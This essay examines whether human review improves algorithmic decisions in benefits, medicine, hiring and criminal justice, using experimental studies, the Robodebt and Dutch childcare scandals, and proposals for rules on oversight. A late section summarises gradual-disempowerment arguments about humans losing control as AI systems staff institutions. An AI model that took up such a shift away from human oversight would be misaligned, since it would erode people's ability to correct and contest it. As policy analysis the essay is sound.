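Human reviewers catch some machine errors, miss many others, and overturn some correct decisions. Whether they improve the results overall depends mainly on how often the system is wrong and whether the reviewer has information the system lacks. Oversight laws are based on the assumption that a competent person with enough authority will usually help. Experiments with doctors, caseworkers, recruiters and judges support this only partly. In two of the worst benefit scandals of recent years, in Australia and the Netherlands, better checks on individual files would have addressed only some of the problems.

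### Two ways for an overseer to fail

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and guidance. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen relied on officials' discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Based on research into how people use algorithms, Green concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight set out in any of these policies.

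Some overseers trust the machine too much. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, and they tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Some regulators reasonably treat constant agreement with a system as a sign that nobody is really checking it, but a reviewer who often disagrees may simply be adding errors.

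Green's explanation is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one's own. Green acknowledges exceptions. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, overrode many of their tool's mistakes. So "cannot reliably" may be too strong as a general verdict, but the finding still puts the burden on governments to show that their own overseers are reliable.

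*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people performed alone, how an AI system performed alone, and how the two performed together. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, the human made the final decision.

People working with AI systems did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large gain. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a small loss. An office that gives its caseworkers a good system will therefore probably make better decisions than before. If the system is already better than the caseworkers, having them approve its outputs will probably lead to worse decisions than using the system alone.

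When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake with about 55 percent accuracy, the AI with about 73 percent, and the two together with about 69 percent. With photographs of birds, people were 81 percent accurate, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

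These were mostly laboratory tasks, the results varied widely, and accuracy is not the only thing that matters in law. If the pattern holds, though, human checks will lose value as systems improve. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5 an experiment that other researchers had run on 61 US federal judges, who had to decide which state's law governed a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges made errors. The experiment used one invented dispute and counted judges as wrong for leaning towards the more sympathetic party, which some people would want a judge to do. On a task like this one, however, a judge who changed the model's answers could only have made them less accurate.

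### Doctors and caseworkers

Doctors have taken part in most of the recent trials. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that looks up medical sources and cites them in its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

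The cases that matter most for oversight are the 48 in which the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. These numbers are small, but the doctors failed to catch most of the wrong answers that seemed to have a supporting source.

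Specialists may be harder to mislead. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which includes a randomised trial with pathologists, reports that accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6 percent of observations and improved more often. Bauer cites a 2023 study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of all readings and the second a share of errors. A good system seldom misleads people, but they may still follow it when it is wrong.

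There is less evidence from welfare work. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food assistance but don't decide their claims. Each answered 45 difficult questions about the rules. Those without help got 49 percent right. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set between 53 and 100 percent.

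Even poor chatbots raised the caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points. But on easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. The best chatbots were right at least 96 percent of the time, yet the caseworkers who used them averaged only 76 percent, because they often rejected correct suggestions. On hard questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions still got 35 percent wrong. If the caseworkers using the best chatbots had been approving a machine's decisions, they would have raised its error rate from at most 4 percent to about 24 percent.

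*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Colorado in which some working unemployment-insurance adjudicators used a language model that drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers. The adjudicators liked it, and its questions were better than those in the historical records. But those who used it did no better and no faster than colleagues in the same trial who worked without it, although it may have made their work more uniform. The trial didn't test whether adjudicators catch errors, but it suggests that staff satisfaction and comparisons with old files are unreliable evidence that a human and a machine work well together.

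### Recruiters with a biased adviser

The European Commission's own research centre ran the largest of these experiments, and its results raise problems for the Commission's laws. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

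One group decided alone. A second had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were at least as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women, but with the biased AI they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, because the professionals partly overrode it to suit their own preferences.

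However, even when the machine's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and her colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Even people who generally distrust a system can shift their choices in the direction of its bias.

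The set-up was artificial, and the advisers were simple statistical models rather than current AI. Still, the AI Act requires systems to let overseers stay aware of automation bias, and in this study an explicit warning about discrimination did not prevent discrimination. The most effective step was to remove gender and nationality from the model before anyone used it. This lowered the lending model's accuracy from 91.7 to 84.5 percent on the data the researchers had used to build it.

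### Judges with a risk score

Courts provide the best evidence from real decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on American judges who receive a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. In the first randomised trial in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendations 70 percent of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those in cases decided without the score. The review finds no sign that judges rely too much on such tools. In one American state, the tool's influence declined over time.

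The trial is also a point in favour of human deciders. Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, calculated that the risk score and a language model would each have made more classification errors than the judge did if they had decided on cash bail in the judge's place.

That result may not extend to better systems, because the risk score was a simple formula with nine factors and the language model is older than today's. An earlier study of bail decisions used a more sophisticated algorithm. Its simulations suggested that following the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. But nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so these estimates depend on assumptions that a randomised trial can partly avoid.

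### When does a review add errors?

An example with invented figures helps explain the experiments. Suppose a benefits office makes 100,000 automated decisions a year and gets 3 percent of them wrong. A reviewer then checks every decision. She corrects 40 percent of the wrong ones, which removes 1,200 of the 3,000 errors, but she also wrongly changes 2 percent of the 97,000 right ones, which adds 1,940. The office ends up with 3,740 errors, 740 more than without her.

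The reviewer is fairly careful, since she leaves 98 percent of the correct decisions alone. But the machine makes far more correct decisions than wrong ones, so she has many more chances to introduce an error than to fix one.

Let *e* be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of right decisions that she spoils. The error rate after review is

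*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

Review reduces errors only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled decisions, that is, if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*s*. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

*e* > *s* / (*c* + *s*)

For this reviewer, the right-hand side is 0.02 / 0.42, or about 4.8 percent. If the system's error rate is below that, she adds more errors than she fixes. At the office's error rate of 3 percent, she would have to turn fewer than about 1.2 percent of the right decisions into wrong ones to reduce errors overall.

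The same calculation works for the doctors who used CORA. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors reached the right answer in 31 of those, but a wrong one in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right. As reviewers of CORA, they therefore raised the number of errors from 92 to 128. At those rates, their review would have left the number of errors unchanged only if CORA had been wrong nearly a quarter of the time. This comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because they were answering multiple-choice questions and could not examine a patient. The study can support opposite conclusions, because the doctors did better with CORA than without it but worse than CORA alone.

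Now suppose the benefits office drops the universal check and reviews only appeals. It receives 5,000 appeals, of which 1,500 concern decisions that really were wrong. The same reviewer corrects 40 percent of these, or 600, and wrongly changes 2 percent of the other 3,500, or 70. Total errors fall from 3,000 to 2,470. She is no more skilled than before, but 30 percent of the decisions she reviews are now wrong, instead of 3 percent.

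She also has one-twentieth as many files, so she could spend twenty times as long on each. If, with the extra time, she corrected 80 percent of the wrong decisions and wrongly changed only 1 percent of the right ones, the total would fall to 1,835.

Reviewing only appeals does nothing for the other 1,500 people with wrong decisions, who never appealed. The office could reach some of them by also reviewing files that the system marks as uncertain, or files from groups whose refusal rate has suddenly risen. The formula counts every error equally, although an office might reasonably accept several wrongful payments to prevent one wrongful refusal.

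Few organisations could apply the formula today, because it requires measuring *e*, *c* and *s* by independently checking a sample of decisions. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking anyone who mentions a human in the loop what effect that person has, and whether any work demonstrates it.

### What helps a reviewer

A reviewer seems most useful when she has relevant information that the system lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 American judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were much less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. So extra information helps only those who can tell what matters. A caseworker who telephones a claimant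 and learns that a deposit was a loan from her sister has an advantage over the software that she would not have if she looked only at the same bank record.

Green thinks it is promising to have reviewers reach a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. Chanda's doctors did this, and they still gave up their right answer in about a third of the cases where CORA's was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions, summarises a 2026 trial in which doctors did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but neither order clearly beat the AI alone. An independent first judgment is still worth requiring for serious decisions. It also leaves a record of what the reviewer would have decided, so an organisation can see how often reviewers abandon a right answer after seeing the machine's.

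The evidence about reviewing time is less direct. In another trial that *AI Consilium* mentions, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. An organisation that buys a system to save staff time may therefore cut the time its reviewers need.

Training helps somewhat, but Green reports that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. The professionals in the Commission's experiment wanted guidance on when to override the system and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both, along with continuous monitoring of results. A specific rule, such as "override if a payslip contradicts the tax record", would probably help more than an hour's lecture on bias.

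Vaccaro and her co-authors found that explanations of AI output made no significant difference on average, and in a study of clinicians that *AI Consilium* cites, visual explanations did not undo the damage from biased advice. These findings are no reason to stop providing explanations, since a refused applicant may still need one in order to appeal.

Human overseers need the authority to overrule a machine, but that authority is of limited use if they can't tell when the machine is wrong. In Poland, managers weakened employment advisers' authority by discouraging overrides. American judges have full authority to depart from the risk score, yet the score did not measurably improve their decisions.

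### Robodebt

In the experiments, a machine's errors are scattered mistakes in an otherwise sound process. In public benefits, some of the worst harm has come from applying a bad rule to everyone. Magesh and colleagues note that a model Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect fraudulent unemployment claims led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people. Australia did something similar on a much larger scale.

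Australian officials had long compared the income benefit recipients reported with their tax records. When the two didn't match, an officer would normally investigate, for instance by asking an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government automated most of this work. At the scheme's peak, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as it had previously sent in a year. Recipients had to disprove the discrepancy themselves. If they didn't reply, or no longer had payslips from years earlier, the system estimated their income by averaging.

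A student might earn A$26,000 from July to December, then lose her job and claim benefits for the rest of the tax year, truthfully reporting no income in those months. The system would divide the A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights, attribute A$1,000 of income to each one, including those in which she received benefits, and calculate a debt that she did not owe.

The software did this sum correctly, but the rule was wrong because entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, which an annual average can't show. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. Ministers and officials went ahead without changing the law.

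Removing the officers made things much worse, since an officer who checked the student's payslips would have cleared her. But some human review remained, and the department disregarded its findings. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department accepted these rulings for the people concerned, did not appeal, and kept using the method on everyone else. It conceded the point in the Federal Court only in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato.

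In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In its July 2023 report, a royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after learning of alleged debts.

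The government refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. It also paid A$112 million, including legal costs, to settle a class action. In September 2025, after the royal commission had revealed new evidence, it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval. That would average about A$1,100 each for 433,000 people. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that twelve current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the code of conduct.

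### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked claims later. From 2013 to 2019 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores by hand, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they received no information about why the model had selected a family.

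People, not the model, chose some of the victims. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 parents, largely because they used the same childminding agency. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly in this case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice.

The size of the bills ruined families. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare. If a family had received €12,000 in a year but could prove payment of only €1,100 of its own €1,200 share, the authority demanded the whole €12,000 back. It also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, often without proper investigation, and then refused them an affordable repayment plan. Human review failed for years even at the highest level, because the Council of State, the highest court for benefit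 cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee blamed the tax authority, ministers, the parliament that had written such a harsh law and the judges who had applied it. The government resigned the following month. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, criticised all three branches of the state again.

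About 70,000 parents applied for redress, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Each receives at least €30,000 and debt relief, and can claim more for further losses. The assessment of those further losses has been slow and was still unfinished at the start of 2026.

The model probably helps to explain why families with a foreign background suffered so often. A reviewer who could see how the model produced its scores might have noticed this pattern and objected. But a missing €100 cost a family €12,000 because of the law and the way the courts read it. A conscientious official with plenty of time and a full explanation of the risk score would have found the same €100 missing, applied the rule correctly and sent the same bill. Only someone with the power to change the rule could have prevented that.

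## Which decisions should stay with humans?

People wrote the rules behind Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair and defended them for years, so human decisions are not necessarily just. A better test is what a person adds to a particular decision. Human judgment seems worth keeping for detention and a few other decisions that can do severe and permanent harm, even if a machine makes fewer mistakes. For routine decisions, especially those in someone's favour, the case for handing more of them to AI systems is good and getting stronger.

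### What people gain from machine decisions

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. The system requests facts about a patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the results arrive. It found the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36 percent of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians scored 47 percent.

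The cases were simulations, the physicians worked alone rather than in specialist teams, and the study did not measure whether patients got better. Its results are even harder to apply to administrative or legal decisions. A diagnosis usually has a right answer that later tests can confirm, but no scan can settle whether a man with back pain is "unable to work". That depends on what the law means by the phrase, which jobs count, and how far the decision-maker believes his account.

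Still, the study weakens the common objection that machines can only process the file they are given. A system that worked like MAI-DxO could have asked the woman who was refused a grant about the source of her deposit.

AI systems can also be more consistent than humans. In Posner and Saran's car accident experiment, human judges followed the law in 52 percent of cases, close to chance, while GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed it every time. The judge's choice of which state's law to apply determined whether the injured woman stood to receive $750,000 or $250,000 for her suffering.

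Speed matters most to people who are waiting. Suppose an office receives 2,000 disability claims a month and its staff can decide 1,800. After two years, 4,800 people are in the queue. If software granted the 600 clearest claims each month and refused none, the staff could clear the backlog within a year.

Langford's *Taming the Digital Leviathan* describes optimists who hope that automation will make legal services more accessible and decisions more predictable, and critics who fear social control, arbitrariness and inequality. The critics often compare the machine with a careful official who has plenty of time, but for someone waiting in a queue, the alternative is no decision. If a machine is clearly better, an authority that insists on a human should also explain its choice to the people who are worse off as a result.

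### Is there a right to a human decision?

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq thinks there is no general right to a human decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. His argument covers decisions that a state makes in large numbers and for which it has enough past data to predict well, such as those on welfare, hiring and bail. It excludes many questions that courts now settle at trial.

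Huq argues that accuracy usually can't justify a right to a human decision, because machines tend to make fewer errors than humans on tasks that either could do. A person's wish to take part in the decision is a better reason, but the law often satisfies it indirectly, as when most criminal defendants speak through a lawyer.

Another possible reason to keep decisions with humans is that people deserve individual consideration. Huq replies that an office can give a machine evidence about the individual, and that human officials rely on generalisations too. But he accepts that statistics are a poor basis for blame. If an office punished a man for fraud because 90 percent of people with his profile had lied, honesty would not have protected him, so the punishment would not encourage honesty.

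Huq also takes seriously the fear that machine decisions shift power towards governments and large companies. But a right that individuals have to invoke one by one would do little to counter this shift, just as individual consent has done little to protect privacy online.

Insisting on human decisions can lead to worse results. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective model that located defective water pipes. People then chose where to dig and found far fewer defective pipes. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, describes Huq's answer to flawed automation as "better machines rather than their substitution with humans."

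In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if its predictions match what happens. Of 100 defendants given a 20 percent risk of missing a hearing, about 20 should miss it. Huq's right is broader and requires the system to avoid relying on flawed training data, meet normal industry standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality.

This standard works well for a regulator, but it gives too little to a person whose case went wrong, because even a well-calibrated system makes some mistakes. Huq mentions Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was found only because one conscientious person looked into it. However well the system worked on average, Taylor needed someone to correct her file.

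Huq would also leave decisions that involve ethical judgment to humans, and wrote in 2020 that machines would not be able to make such judgments in the foreseeable future. Language models can now discuss ethical questions at length, so this technical limit is less certain than it was. A society might still want people to settle such questions because it believes that only people should have the authority to do so, whatever machines can do.

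### Being heard, and having someone to answer

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They also warn that relying on quantifiable data changes the decision itself. For example, an assessor might ask a man with multiple sclerosis how he manages at home. If the software only records how many metres he can walk, the office assesses his walking distance instead of how he manages.

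A machine may sometimes treat people with more dignity than a person would. Huq suggests that welfare claimants, whom officials and neighbours often look down on, might find an automated interface less humiliating, and notes that users of the therapy program Woebot found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. This is plausible for someone filling in a form, but much less convincing for someone about to go to jail. However accurate the machine is, nobody with the power to let him go has listened to him.

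A human decision-maker can also be held accountable for the result. Posner and Saran doubt that voters or political elites would accept a machine judge that they could not influence through appointments. But the authority remains responsible even when a machine decides, and an official who merely signs refusals does more to absorb blame than to prevent errors. Accountability is therefore a good reason to put a named person in charge of a system, with the power to stop it, but a weaker reason to assign a person to every file.

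### Exceptions, repeated errors and lost skills

Lawmakers can't foresee every case. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three things to consider before applying a data-driven rule to someone: how much the rule takes the individual into account, how uncertain it is, and how much harm a mistake would do. A bank could reasonably use a rough rule to choose which customers receive a leaflet, but it would need a much better one to decide whether to repossess someone's house.

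Discretion also helps the law change. In the car accident experiment, the judges applied the $250,000 cap on damages in 31 percent of cases, although the law required it in 46 percent. The sample is too small to be sure, but Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought the cap was unjust to a badly injured woman. In 2019, soon after the judges took part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the real cap as unconstitutional. Until then, a machine that followed the law perfectly would have applied the cap every time the law required it.

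In an earlier experiment, *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o followed precedent in a war crimes case more faithfully than professional judges had. They asked whether this made it a better or worse judge, and the answer depends partly on who should have discretion. When a supreme court strikes down a law, it gives public reasons and everyone benefits, whereas a trial judge who quietly avoids the law helps one person. The next judge may use the same freedom to act on a prejudice. An office could give most of its discretion to a few people who handle unusual cases and can propose changes to the rule, as long as the AI system or the claimant can refer those cases to them.

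Machines are also more likely to repeat the same error. If one of a hundred caseworkers misunderstands the rule on loans, about 1 percent of claimants are at risk, but the same misunderstanding in software puts all of them at risk. A programmer can correct the error for everyone at once, but only if someone notices it and wants it fixed. Under Robodebt, the department kept using its method long after appeals tribunals had rejected it.

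People who stop making decisions eventually lose the ability to make them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, describes institutions that treat human deliberation as an expensive delay, hand over more decisions, and end up with no one able to contest the results. An office could prevent some of this by having its staff decide, say, one file in twenty from scratch, which would also show how often they disagree with the AI system. But this costs money every year and has no visible benefit until something goes wrong, so it is an obvious target for budget cuts.

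### Can many reasonable transfers add up to a loss of control?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence without any AI system rebelling. In its account, states serve their people partly because of elections and partly because governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. An official can decline to apply a cruel rule to the letter, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

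If AI systems did most of the work and staffed government offices, and taxes on their profits funded the state, the government would depend much less on its citizens. People might still vote, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft, explain and carry out the laws. Kulveit and colleagues think people would also lose influence over the economy and culture, and that losing influence in one area would make it harder to resist losing it in the others. In the worst case, people could no longer secure even their basic needs.

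People could lose influence over decisions without anyone intending it. A ministry might automate to shorten its queues, and a court might do so to clear its backlog. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how individually reasonable choices like these could together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives. The loss would be permanent only if people also had no realistic way to restore their influence.

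Huq observes that machine decisions make state power cheaper to use, and that requiring human involvement makes it harder to use. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a limited example. Once officers no longer had to investigate each discrepancy by hand, the department could pursue far more people. The need to pay officers had limited the damage a bad policy could do, although nobody had designed it as a safeguard.

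Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. Jedlička expects resistance, and perhaps major conflict, well before catastrophe. There is some evidence for this, since residents of Flint got rid of a model that worked and Dutch campaigners defeated SyRI in court.

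But the campaigners won because judges read their arguments and had the power to act on them. If courts and ministries came to depend on systems that their staff could not understand, the same protest might achieve less. The theory is also a forecast, and nobody has yet shown that automating benefits or fines has reduced citizens' influence over their government. Relying on a machine does not always mean losing power, either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, treats deference to them as not inherently a problem.

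The argument matters even to someone who doubts the worst case, because it means that an authority can't judge a transfer only by its results. It should also ask whether people could take the decision back, which requires staff who can still do the work and a contract that the authority can end. The pressure to delegate also varies, because an army or company that keeps slow human decision-makers may lose to a rival that doesn't, while a welfare office has no such rival, so a country can usually keep its caseworkers if it wants to.

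Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight among their remedies but expect it to serve mostly as a stopgap. The more value companies and governments give up by following a rule, the more reason they have to get around it.

### Which reasons will last?

Accuracy is already a weak reason for keeping decisions with humans in some fields, and it will get weaker. Two older models that Posner and Saran tested followed the law only half the time, slightly less often than the judges did. Unforeseen cases should also become less of a problem as systems learn to ask questions and recognise unusual cases, though somebody must still have the authority to make exceptions.

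Errors at scale will probably become rarer but harder to find, because people stop looking for mistakes in a system that is nearly always right. The arguments about lost skills and gradual disempowerment grow stronger as machines improve, because offices will hand over more decisions and fewer people will be able to check the results.

Two reasons for leaving a decision with humans do not depend on how well an AI system performs. First, someone has to choose between conflicting values, such as a defendant's freedom and a possible victim's safety, and better predictions do not settle that choice. Second, some people want another person to hear them before the state does them serious harm. Better engineering cannot remove this wish, though one can consider it less important than preventing errors.

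### Five ways to draw the line

A legislature could **list the decisions reserved for humans**, as the EU's Platform Work Directive does for suspending a worker's account. A list makes clear which decisions need a human, and courts can enforce it easily. But lists go out of date, and an authority can comply with one while letting an AI system decide an earlier step, such as whom to investigate.

**Limits graded by stakes and reversibility**, as in UNESCO's Recommendation, are more flexible. But someone has to do the grading, and an agency that wants to automate has a reason to call its decisions reversible.

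Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting one, and to produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. Unlike a fixed list of decisions reserved for humans, this rule can adapt as machines improve.

Showing that a system makes fewer errors than staff requires checking many decisions. Suppose staff get 8 percent of decisions wrong and a new system is expected to get 4 percent wrong. The agency would need independent checks of about 550 decisions by staff and 550 by the system to have a four-in-five chance of confirming the difference by the usual statistical standard. To have the same chance of confirming that difference for a minority that makes up 5 percent of claimants, it would need checks of about 11,000 of each, unless it sampled that group more heavily.

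**Human review on request**, the model Britain now uses, focuses on people who think something went wrong. It misses those who never ask, and it can favour those who ask without good reason. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents appealing against low marks that their children deserved. If flawed human reviewers give in to some of these parents, errors increase and wealthy families benefit.

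The article therefore recommends institutional oversight of the whole system instead of checks on each case. This oversight can find recurring errors and correct them for everyone, including people who never complain. But an audit often comes too late for the people already affected, and it achieves little unless the auditor can order the agency to change.

The table shows what each rule would allow if a government used it alone.

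| Rule | Parking fine | End of a disability benefit | Pre-trial detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved list | Machine | Human, if the legislature lists it | Human |
| Stakes and reversibility | Machine | Human before payments stop | Human |
| Proof of better results | Machine, after a simple test | Machine, if the agency can show what a right answer is | Machine, if trials show better results |
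| Review on request | Machine, then a human if the driver objects | Machine, then a human if the claimant asks | Machine, then a human once the defendant is in jail |
| Institutional oversight | Machine, with audits | Machine, with audits | Machine, with audits |

### A parking fine

A camera photographs a car in a loading bay, and the owner receives a €60 fine. All five rules rightly let the machine decide, because the city can test the system by comparing a few hundred photographs with the fines, and it can correct a mistake almost completely by refunding the fine.

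Some drivers will have an excuse that the camera can't see, such as a passenger having a heart attack. Review on request works well for a driver like this, who knows what happened and can prove it with a hospital record. It works less well when a tree has hidden the sign, because many drivers will pay €60 to avoid the trouble, and the city might collect thousands of unlawful fines before anybody objects. An auditor who noticed that one bay produced ten times as many fines as the next would find the problem quickly.

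A case can also become serious later. If an unpaid €60 grows to €400 and a bailiff is due to visit, a person should review the case before the visit.

### The end of a disability benefit

A man with multiple sclerosis has good weeks and bad weeks. He answers the annual questionnaire during a good week, and the system classifies him as able to work.

The rules lead to different results in this case. Review on request is a poor safeguard for him because the people who most need this benefit may be too ill to appeal. An audit might show that the system ends payments unusually often for people whose symptoms come and go, but only after many of them have lost their income. A requirement of proof is hard to meet because no later event shows whether he was entitled. The agency could compare the system's results with those of an experienced panel that had examined the same claimants, but this would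 measure agreement with the panel, which might share the agency's habits.

It is probably best to let the AI system renew a benefit but have only a person end it, after talking to the claimant. Suppose the agency reviews 10,000 people a year, the system proposes to stop 1,500 payments, and a proper conversation and decision take three hours. Those cases would take 4,500 hours, or about three full-time officials. Giving all 10,000 people the same attention would take nineteen officials.

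If the official decides to end the payments, they should continue until any appeal is over. This also costs money, but it makes the decision much easier to reverse. Audits and published error rates are still necessary, because otherwise an official who always agrees with the system would go unnoticed.

### Pre-trial detention

One example is a court's decision whether to jail a woman accused of burglary until her trial. A list of decisions reserved for humans would show most clearly whether a person must make it. Human rights treaties already come close to such a list by requiring the authorities to bring her promptly before a judge. American law has moved in the same direction. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in judging whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and Huq takes this to rule out fully automated bail.

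The objection to reserving decisions for humans is serious. If simulations of bail decisions are right, a good algorithm could jail far fewer people without increasing crime. A country that insists on human judges would then keep some people in jail to uphold a principle that doesn't benefit them.

A partial solution is to let a system release low-risk defendants within hours, but allow only a judge to detain anyone. The treaties protect people against detention, so a defendant would lose nothing by being released automatically. This would achieve much of the gain in speed and leave judges more time for the hard cases. The state would still have to prove that the system releases the right people, since a mistaken release could seriously harm a victim. It would also have to make sure that judges did not treat defendants as dangerous just because the system had not released them.

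Better predictions would not settle what counts as fair. Suppose a score sorts defendants from two districts into high and low risk. In both districts, half of the high-risk group and a tenth of the low-risk group would commit another crime if released, so the score is equally reliable in each. But 400 of 1,000 defendants in the poor district are high-risk, compared with 200 of 1,000 in the rich one. If the court jails every high-risk defendant, it jails 27 percent of those in the poor district who would not have committed another crime, and 12 percent of those in the rich one.

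Huq notes that studies of bail tools have found that making one measure of error equal makes another unequal. A human judge who relied on the same facts would face the same problem. A more accurate score would reduce the difference, but someone would still have to decide which inequality to accept. A legislature or a court should make that choice in public, so that it isn't hidden in a program's settings.

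### What could a treaty say, and who would accept it?

*The International Community's Need for Human Oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, a Michigan Journal of International Law blog post written before the EU adopted its AI Act, proposes a treaty requiring human oversight in employment, education and criminal justice. The treaty would require overseers to have the same abilities as the draft Act did, including being able to override and stop a system. Oversight would vary with the context, and systems that people could oversee less closely would need more testing.

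The proposal is clear, but it leaves out welfare and credit, and it would require oversight whether or not the overseers improve anything. A better clause might reserve the decision to detain someone for a person with the power to release them. A person who can change the result would have to review any other decision that seriously harms someone before the harm becomes permanent. The clause would also require states to let an independent body test their systems and publish the error rates.

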